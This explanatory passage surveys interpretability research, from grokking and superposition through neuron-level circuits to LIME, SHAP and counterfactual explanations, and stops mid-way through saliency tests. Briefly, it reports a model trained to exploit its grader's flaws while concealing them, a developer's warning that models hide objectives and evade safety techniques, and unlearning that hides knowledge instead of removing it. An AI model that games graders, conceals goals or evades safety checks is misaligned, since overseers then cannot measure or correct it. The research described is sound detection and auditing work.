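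Power, Burda and colleagues named the effect in *Grokking* (2022), after a word for deep understanding from a Robert Heinlein novel. Their clearest example is division modulo 97, which uses only the numbers 0 to 96 and starts again at 0 after 96. In this arithmetic 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. The full division table has 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no hint that 5 comes after 4. The network was a small transformer, the type behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights.

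The network was almost perfect on the half of the data it had seen in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved until about step 100,000 and became almost perfect only near step 1,000,000. An engineer who had reasonably stopped at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

The delay was sometimes shorter. For the million-step run, the team turned off weight decay, a setting that pulls all the weights slightly towards zero at every step, to show how late the improvement could come. Long delays were typical when the training set was barely large enough. With more data, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose more or less together. For a table of permutations, when the network had 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median wait by 40–50%. For one formula that was more complicated, the network only memorised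 the entries it had seen, even with 95% of the table.

Grokking is an example of learning opacity, because the researchers had the code, the data and every weight and still did not expect it. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) have since partly explained it in *Omnigrok*, tracing it to the overall size of the weights. Many sizes allow a low loss on the training data, but only a middle range gives a low loss on new data, and a network that starts with weights that are too large can take a long time to reach that range. Using this idea, they produced grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in networks trained on arithmetic. Because they could turn the effect on and off, their explanation has much better support than one made up afterwards.

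Neel Nanda, who analysed how a similar network works, told Quanta Magazine that the general solution forms gradually while the network still relies on memorised answers, so accuracy jumps suddenly even though the underlying change is slow. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), Miller, O'Neill and Bui found the same delayed improvement in much simpler methods such as linear regression, so the complexity of neural networks can't fully explain it.

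There is also some evidence that networks with different weights can be alike at a coarser level. Zhong and colleagues named two of the algorithms their networks learned "clock" and "pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as versions of one more abstract procedure. These successes come from tiny networks doing tasks that mathematicians understand completely. Even there, only about 40% of the algorithms Zhong's team found were of those two kinds, and the team had not been able to decipher the rest by the time of Quanta's 2024 article.

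### What developers say about their own models

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Nobody can say precisely, he wrote, why a model summarising a financial document chooses one word over another. He repeated his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions in which a model develops, but they don't design the mechanisms that result. Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, said of neural networks in general that "by default, we have no idea how they work".

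Amodei called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". That may be too strong. Aspirin is a partial precedent, though the unexplained part was the human body, which nobody had built. In a footnote, Amodei listed economies, snowflakes and human evolution as systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. He was willing to bet that within five to ten years researchers would have a reliable way to diagnose problems inside even very advanced models. He acknowledged in the essay that Anthropic has a commercial interest in this work, but his description of the problem matches what independent researchers report.

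In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that covered an internal model it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was "less confident" in this assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in what its models could do.

In October, Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Its ability to measure how well the models' aims match its own "may decline as a result", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon, and Dario Amodei’s reputation*. Companies have legal reasons to list every possible risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely the decline is.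 Still, Amodei's essay was about not seeing inside the models, whereas these warnings are about measuring them from outside, which people rely on when they can't see inside.

Some critics think that "nobody knows how it works" exaggerates the problem. Ratti argues that opacity affects only part of a machine learning system. People define the problem, select and clean the data, choose the measure of success and decide where to use the result. If a model is meant to detect tumours, someone has to decide whether a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, and that decision shapes the system even if nobody can interpret its weights. Opacity also matters more for some purposes than others. In cancer research, an opaque model does little to explain how a tumour develops, but it can sort tumours into types, which researchers can check against clinical and laboratory measurements.

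Ratti is right about the process around the model, and the slogan is false if it refers to the training procedure or the arithmetic. But knowing the human choices he lists isn't enough to know which patterns the network learned. An engineer can justify every decision she made about the loan model and still not know whether it lowers people's scores for moving house.

Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, makes a more practical objection in VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*. He warns against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that people can't responsibly use or regulate a system unless they fully understand how it works inside. Society judges most technologies by how reliably they perform under real conditions, and some effective safety measures, such as filtering a model's answers, don't require looking inside the model. This is a good argument where people can test performance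 well, but the bank can do that only for the loans it grants. The argument is weakest for the most capable models, because a developer that can no longer measure what its model can do has less evidence of reliable performance to give in place of an explanation.

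## How much of a network can now be read from the inside

Engineers examining a bank's loan network might find a neuron that responds to recent changes of address. They would then know what that neuron does, but not why the network refused a particular applicant, since other neurons may have affected her score more. Even a full explanation of her refusal wouldn't tell them how the network will score people unlike anyone in the loans it was trained on, such as a borrower paid in a foreign currency. Interpretability research, the study of what the parts of a trained network compute, has made uneven progress on these questions.

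### A small network explained almost in full

Researchers have come closest to answering all of these questions for a network that does one kind of addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, so that 50 + 80 gives 17, the remainder when 130 is divided by 113. The transformer had one layer with 512 neurons and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It first memorised those pairs and much later got nearly all the others right, which is another case of grokking.

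The team worked out that the network adds by rotation. Picture a dial with 113 marks. Turning it by 50 marks and then by 80 takes it once around and on to mark 17, so the wrap-around happens by itself. The network does this in four steps:

1. The first weights turn each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the frequency k is how many marks the dial moves for each unit.
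2. The middle of the network combines the points for a and b, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the last weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 if c is right and lower if it is wrong.
4. The network does all this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results. The answer with the highest total wins.

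At frequency 14, the number 50 sits at an angle of 70.1° and 80 sits at 328.1°. The first identity gives 0.34 × 0.85 − 0.94 × (−0.53) ≈ 0.79. This is the cosine of 38.2°, the angle of 17. One frequency would not be enough, though, because 25 sits only 3.2° away from 17. The other frequencies separate the two, as these scores show (they count every frequency equally, while the real network gives some more weight than others):

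| Frequency | Score for 17 | Score for 18 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The waves in the weights could still be a by-product of some other method, so the team altered the network to test whether it relied on them. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the predictions much worse, while deleting everything else cut the loss by 70%. The team also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. The other 79 neurons fit such formulas less well, so even this account is incomplete.

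The analysis took a lot of manual work, and it covered only one small network with one task. Nanda and colleagues also had no general way to predict when in training the jump in accuracy would happen.

The same analysis seemed not to work on networks trained to multiply. Researchers found all frequencies at once in them and suspected that they used a different, less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the researchers' use of waves suited to addition. Replacing each number with its discrete logarithm turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the network is analyzed in these terms, only a few frequencies remain and the neurons fall into clean groups. A network can therefore look illegible because the method of analysis doesn't suit it, and researchers now disagree about whether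 they made the same mistake with neurons in general.

### Neurons with several meanings

In much larger networks, many neurons seemed to have no single meaning. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) quotes an early description of a neuron in an image model that responds to "two types of animal faces, and also to car bodies". Cammarata recalled in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the most famous such neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

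Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. These neurons make a network's decisions harder to explain. If a neuron in the loan network responded both to a recent change of address and to loans for boats, the engineers could not tell from its activity alone which of the two had counted against the applicant.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features (properties of the input, such as "a car is present") than it has neurons. Each feature would be represented by a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons, instead of a single neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this can happen. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important.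 When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, in directions that formed a pentagon.

Rarity matters because a feature can be separated from the others when it appears alone. In a pentagon, the directions of neighbouring features are 72° apart. If only feature A is present, with a strength of 1, the reading is 1 in A's direction, 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) in its two neighbours' directions, and −0.81 in the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only A.

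Now suppose A and C are both present, with B between them. Each of their readings falls to 0.19, which the cut-off removes, and B's rises to 0.62. The network would output B, which is absent, and miss A and C. But if each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more appear together in only about 8% of cases. A network with thousands of neurons also has far more room for features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

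This showed that superposition is possible but did not establish that it explains the cat-and-car neuron. Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic neurons are an observation and that superposition is one of at least four possible explanations for them.

### Learned features

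If superposition is right, researchers should look for directions and not for neurons. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the internal values of the first. It takes a list of those values, x, and turns it into a much longer list, f, in which nearly all entries are zero. It then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σf. The first term penalizes differences between x and its copy x̂, and the second penalizes using many entries of f at once. Each entry of f is a candidate feature, which people name by looking at the texts that activate it most.

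In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* reported that artificially switching on one of these features changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways. It also described the number of features as a "knob", with larger sets giving a finer picture of the model. This is convenient, but it makes it harder to tell whether a given feature is a real part of the network or a result of the setting. The features also never reproduce the network perfectly, so some of its computation is left in an error term that nobody can interpret.

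### Dallas, Texas, Austin

To explain a model's answer, we need to know how its features affect one another as well as what they mean. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace these effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a stand-in for the model that replaced its neurons with 30 million learned features. For a single prompt, they could then graph which features raised or lowered which others in producing the next word.

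One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which promoted "Austin" together with features for naming a capital. This suggests that the model wasn't just repeating an answer memorised from similar sentences.

The graph describes the stand-in, so the team tested it on the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave a word that was not a capital. The strongest evidence came when they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which it would not have done if it had only memorised a sentence about Dallas.

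This is good but incomplete evidence about why the model said "Austin" on this occasion. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. The stand-in copied the original's attention patterns (which determine what information moves from one word to another) without explaining them.

The same method can detect things that a model does not disclose. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit known flaws in the program that graded its answers, and had penalised it for mentioning them. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these flaws that was active in all 100 short dialogues, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the dialogue format. One of the model's habits was to add an unrequested verse to a poem, and suppressing this and related features cut the probability of that from about 48% to 12%. For another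 habit, recommending chocolate in recipes, the strongest paths bypassed these features. The team also knew about the hidden goal beforehand, which made it easier to find.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The published cases are the successes. A bank that had to explain every refusal could not rely on this method. Nor could it rely on asking a language model to explain itself, since the model can misdescribe even how it adds two numbers.

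### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with learned features on a grammar test, which checked whether Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, picks "is" or "are" to match the subject of a sentence. The researchers left a chosen group of neurons alone, set all the others to their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons preserved nearly all of it.

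Learned features did no better than individual neurons. Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features partly because researchers measured the neurons' values after each layer had mixed them together. Circuits built from those mixed values were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the unmixed values.

The team then repeated the Dallas experiment in a version of Llama and found 257 neurons that contributed substantially to the answer. They picked out by hand 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups as the features in Claude. Picking by hand makes the match less impressive, but interventions support it, since changing the strength of any group except the one for "state" changed the model's answer. A single neuron could make the model name the state instead of its capital in most of the 50 questions.

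In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, which introduced the idea of superposition. Cammarata now thinks they misread the circuit and that no later part of the network reassembles the car feature. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were interpretable, but after changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret.

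For language models, Cammarata offers a preliminary estimate from Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. Neurons in such models can produce positive or negative values, and the estimate counts the two separately. About 90% have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

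Much of this change may come from counting differently. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later also "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself". Cammarata counts this as one job that grew, while a stricter judge might count two or three. The essay acknowledges that the percentage depends on such choices and on how many weak activations one includes. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

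In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, reported more systematic tests. The team used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many specialised groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The team also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron tested. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text rarely matches a neuron's description.

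A harder test was to switch a neuron off and fill in its strong activations with values guessed from its description. These guesses undid 73% as much of the damage as perfect guesses would have. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. They used a technique for finding the concepts a model is about to put into words, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One neuron in Llama responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at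 once about 1% of the time or less.

Whether the John neuron has one meaning depends on the criterion. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several that researchers use, including responding to a coherent set of inputs, having a short description, and playing a single causal role. A neuron can meet one criterion and fail another, so the 90% and 1% figures measure different things, and neither directly contradicts the older, lower figures.

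However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, gave less complete and less understandable explanations than certain combinations of neurons. Cammarata's point about architecture might explain this, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Larger models need more neurons

The Goodfire result came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied a similar test to 23 open models and asked how many neurons each must keep per token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary models (those that are not mixtures of experts), the share fell as the models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3. But the number of neurons rose:

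| Family | Smallest to largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse when the count includes the neurons that process every token, a group Tigges and colleagues left untouched. The model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

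These numbers are compatible with the finding that 200 neurons were enough for "is" or "are". That test covered one choice between two words, whereas inneratom-ai tested what a model needs to predict ordinary text almost as well as before. An explanation of one word can leave out most of the 286,000 neurons, because many of them do routine work such as keeping the sentence in English. But a paragraph of advice has a hundred or more words, and each depends on the ones before it.

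The worked examples so far mostly cover topics such as verb endings, state capitals and rhymes. No one has yet used readable neurons to explain in comparable detail why a model recommended one medical treatment over another. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group them.

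Two of the largest teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Nanda's group at Google DeepMind announced the change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues). A year later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that does not show in a model's words and on finding its causes afterwards. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Both teams can make progress on catching such misbehaviour without explaining everything a model does, but fewer people are now working towards the kind of complete account that Nanda's team gave for addition.

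### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Nanda's team could check every possible input to its network. Nobody can do this for a language model, so an explanation would have to hold for prompts that no one has tried. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that this is the real test and that describing neurons on familiar text doesn't meet it. testingthewaters proposes checking whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does, using nonsense, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Goodfire's accuracy figures don't show whether an explanation would pass this test, because they measure predictions of a neuron's activity, not of the model's behaviour.

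In an early practical test, described in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. These neurons generally beat keyword searches but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company that only wants to flag harmful text would therefore usually do better, for now, with a trained classifier.

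The neurons were more useful for auditing, where they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that extra training had put into a model. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about hacking. Such a model scores lower on questions about hacking, as it would if the knowledge were gone. Inside the models, however, most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

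## Simple models and explanations added afterwards

If a bank can't trace a refusal through its network neuron by neuron, it has two other ways to explain the decision. It can replace the network with a model that people can read, such as a short list of rules. Or it can keep the network and use a separate method to explain each decision afterwards, which researchers call post hoc explanation.

For a system to be explainable, the account that people get has to be true as well as understandable. Accuracy doesn't guarantee this, and a system can score well for bad reasons. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a program that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into ones about Christianity and ones about atheism. It was right about 94% of the messages held back for testing, but it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have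 nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group, so the word was a good clue in that collection but would be useless elsewhere.

Explaining a decision doesn't justify it. If a bank turned an applicant down because of the street she lives in, saying so would explain the refusal without making it acceptable. Explaining a model is also different from disclosing its code or weights, since the bank can give her a good explanation without publishing either.

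*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) defines explanations as answers to questions that help someone understand the thing being explained. This definition is useful because "Why did the bank refuse me?" can mean several questions. Much of the trouble with post hoc explanations comes from correctly answering a question the applicant didn't ask.

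### Models simple enough to read

Some models need no separate explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, printed one in full. It predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
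3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, this list is about as accurate as COMPAS, the secret program that American courts use. It also lets a 19-year-old man see that his age and sex alone produced the prediction, so he knows what to object to.

The list looks like a rule of thumb, but a computer found it by searching for the rules that minimise

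share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but mathematical shortcuts let the program find the best one for the Broward County data in under a minute.

A scorecard is another readable form. One that Rudin reproduces gives a person leaving prison a point for two or more prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for arrests under local ordinances and one for being 18 to 24, and takes a point off for being 40 or over. The total s corresponds to a risk of arrest within three years of

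risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − s))

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, has 2 points and a risk of 73.1%, while a 45-year-old with the same record has 0 points and a risk of 26.9%.

A scorecard is readable only when it is short, because a sum of thousands of small weights is as hard to follow in a scorecard as in a spam filter.

### The pneumonia model

The best-known example of what people can learn by reading a model comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network did best. In 86% of random pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, it gave the higher risk to the patient who died, compared with 77% for a standard weighted formula.

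Another model in the project consisted of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The doctors could explain that hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so good that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home patients with asthma who needed that care to survive.

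The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients because it had learned from the same records and had probably picked up the same pattern. They also worried about other patterns that no one had noticed.

Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, returned to the problem with colleagues in 2015. They used an additive model, which works out a separate contribution for each fact about the patient, plus some for pairs of facts, and adds them all up:

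score = f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Each contribution can be a curve of any shape, which a doctor can view on a graph. The asthma effect appeared again. A history of chest pain or heart disease also appeared beneficial, probably for similar reasons. Doctors could correct or delete these terms without changing the rest of the model. The additive model was about as accurate as the more complex methods in the comparison.

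Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem. Those patients had also received the better care, so the pattern would have held and a model that used it would have scored well. With a readable model, someone who knows how hospitals treat asthma can notice that the rule is dangerous, but a reader without that knowledge would probably miss it.

### LIME on a loan model with four cases

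To see how post hoc methods work, suppose the bank's model uses only two facts, income and debt, and each is either low or high. The model gives an approval probability, and the bank lends if this is at least 0.5:

| | High debt | Low debt |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| High income | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The model gives an applicant with low income and low debt a score of 0.3, and the bank refuses her. Anyone who can see the model's table of scores needs no further explanation. Methods that add explanations afterwards are meant for models whose tables would be far too large to print, but with a model this small we can check their explanations against the table.

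LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the discussion-group messages. It imitates a complex model with a simple formula that only has to be right near one case:

1. Make altered copies of the applicant by changing some of her facts. With two facts there are only four versions, including the original.
2. Run each version through the model, which gives 0.3, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5.
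3. Give each version a weight that gets smaller the more it differs from the applicant. Suppose the weight is 1 for the original, 0.5 for one change and 0.25 for two.
4. Find the simple formula g that minimises the weighted squared differences from the model f, that is, Σ weight × (f − g)², while keeping the number of facts in g small.

Raising her income adds 0.6 if her debt is low and 0.3 if it is high. The low-debt comparison counts twice as much because it is closer to her, so the formula gives high income (2 × 0.6 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.5. In the same way, high debt gets −(2 × 0.1 + 0.4) / 3 = −0.2. The whole formula is

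g = 0.33 + 0.5 × (high income) − 0.2 × (high debt)

LIME's explanation is therefore that low income counted 0.5 against her and low debt counted 0.2 in her favour. This summary is fair but approximate. For someone with high income and high debt, the formula gives 0.63 and the model gives 0.5. No formula of this kind can be exact, because the effect of income depends on debt.

The weights were also an arbitrary choice. If all four versions count equally, the two numbers become 0.45 and 0.25, which makes income about twice as important as debt. If the distant versions count for almost nothing, the numbers become 0.6 and 0.1, which makes income six times as important. The bank cannot determine from the loan model which weighting is right.

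Twenty facts with two possible values each have more than a million combinations, so LIME tries a random sample of them. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. A given set of facts also can't capture everything that may affect a model's output. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME explains image models by hiding patches of the picture, and no single patch is responsible for the overall tone.

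### Shapley values and the choice of a baseline

Another popular method, called SHAP, borrows an idea from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its members according to what each contributed. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which treats the facts about an applicant as the members and the model's output as the winnings.

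The calculation starts from a baseline, such as some other applicant, and replaces the baseline's facts with the real applicant's facts one at a time. A fact's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that fact is replaced, taken over every order in which one could replace them. For n facts, the value of fact i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of facts that doesn't contain i. Here |S| is the number of facts in S, and v(S) is the model's output when the facts in S have the applicant's values and the other facts have the baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i.

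The model gives a score of 0.5 to a baseline with high income and high debt. If income changes first, the score falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and changing debt then raises it to 0.3. If debt changes first, the score rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and changing income then lowers it to 0.3. Income's average contribution is (−0.3 − 0.6) / 2 = −0.45, and debt's is (0.1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.25. These add up to −0.2, the full change from 0.5 to 0.3.

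With the worst case as the baseline (low income and high debt), the output is 0.2. The applicant also has low income, so replacing it changes nothing and income gets 0. Debt gets 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. With the best case as the baseline (high income and low debt), the output is 0.9. The applicant also has low debt, so debt gets 0 and income gets 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6.

So the same method, applied correctly to the same refusal, gives income a value of either 0 or −0.6. The value is 0 when the question is why she got 0.3 and not 0.2, because both applicants have low incomes. It is −0.6 when the question is why she got 0.3 and not 0.9. A bank could truthfully send her the first answer, "income 0, debt +0.1", and she would probably conclude that her income didn't matter.

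SHAP users commonly average over many past applicants instead of picking one baseline. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, income gets −0.26 and debt gets 0.09. But if most past applicants had low incomes, the value for income would be closer to zero, even for the same model and applicant.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three desirable properties. The contributions must add up to the output, a missing fact must get no credit, and a fact must not lose credit when the model changes so that the fact matters at least as much as before. This proof, often cited as a reason to trust the method, applies only after someone has decided what "missing" means. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list several ways of deciding this and call the uniqueness proof meaningless because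 the results differ so much.

One of these ways fills in the missing facts with values typical of people who share the known ones. This avoids absurd combinations, such as a pensioner aged 19, but it can give credit to facts that the model doesn't use. In an example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), an unused fact gets as much credit as a used fact that is correlated with it. If a loan model uses income but not postcode, a lender using this version of the method could tell an applicant that her postcode counted against her.

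The explanation also depends on which output the bank explains. Kumar and Chandran (2021) found in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* that the most important fact, and even the sign of a contribution, can differ depending on whether one explains the probability, its log-odds or the final decision. The loan model shows a mild form of this. Against the baseline with high income and high debt, low debt contributes 0.25 when the bank explains the probability. When the bank explains the decision, coded as 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal, debt contributes 0 and income contributes −1.

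### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refused to lend to someone earning £30,000 a year but would have lent to them if they had earned £45,000.

In the four-case model there are three changes to try. Higher income alone gives 0.9, which is enough. Higher debt alone gives 0.2, which isn't. Changing both gives 0.5, which is just enough but is a bigger change than necessary. The explanation is therefore that the bank would have lent to her if her income had been high. This agrees with the Shapley value of −0.6, because the best-case applicant differs from her only in income:

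| Method | Low income | Low debt |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, with the weights above | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| Shapley, worst-case baseline | 0 | +0.1 |
| Shapley, best-case baseline | −0.6 | 0 |
| Shapley, average of all four baselines | −0.26 | +0.09 |
| Counterfactual | Higher income would have been enough | No change needed |

For a real model, a computer searches for an altered input x′ that is close to the applicant's input x and gives the desired output y′. It minimises

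λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises distance from the applicant. The search increases λ until the output is close enough. To compare changes in different facts, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that fact typically varies. If incomes typically differ from the middle value by €10,000 and debts by €2,000, earning €5,000 more counts as 0.5 and owing €3,000 less counts as 1.5, so the search would favour the change in income.

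A poor measure of distance gives absurd results. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. When they used plain squared distance, the search proposed grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the adjusted measure, the answers were sensible, and some showed that race affected the predictions. One Black student would have had an average predicted first-year grade if the student had scored 33.5 on the entrance exam and been white.

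The explanations for the white students didn't mention race, although the network used it for everyone. A counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that race affected the prediction, but race may also have affected a prediction whose counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because each counterfactual gives only one way of reaching the other outcome.

A counterfactual is easy to verify, unlike LIME's formula, because the bank can run the altered application through the model. However, the search for a counterfactual doesn't account for how one change in an applicant's life can cause another. An applicant who takes a better-paid job, for example, may score lower for length of employment. A counterfactual is also much more useful to someone who accepts the decision than to someone who thinks the bank was wrong, as Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!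 Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*.

### Tests with random networks and rigged models

Anyone can check an explanation against the table when a model uses only two facts. This is not possible for a network that classifies photographs, so researchers had to find indirect ways to test explanations of such networks.

A common way to explain an image network's output is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that such a map should depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer backwards or in a single layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that there was no meaningful link between image and label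 to learn.

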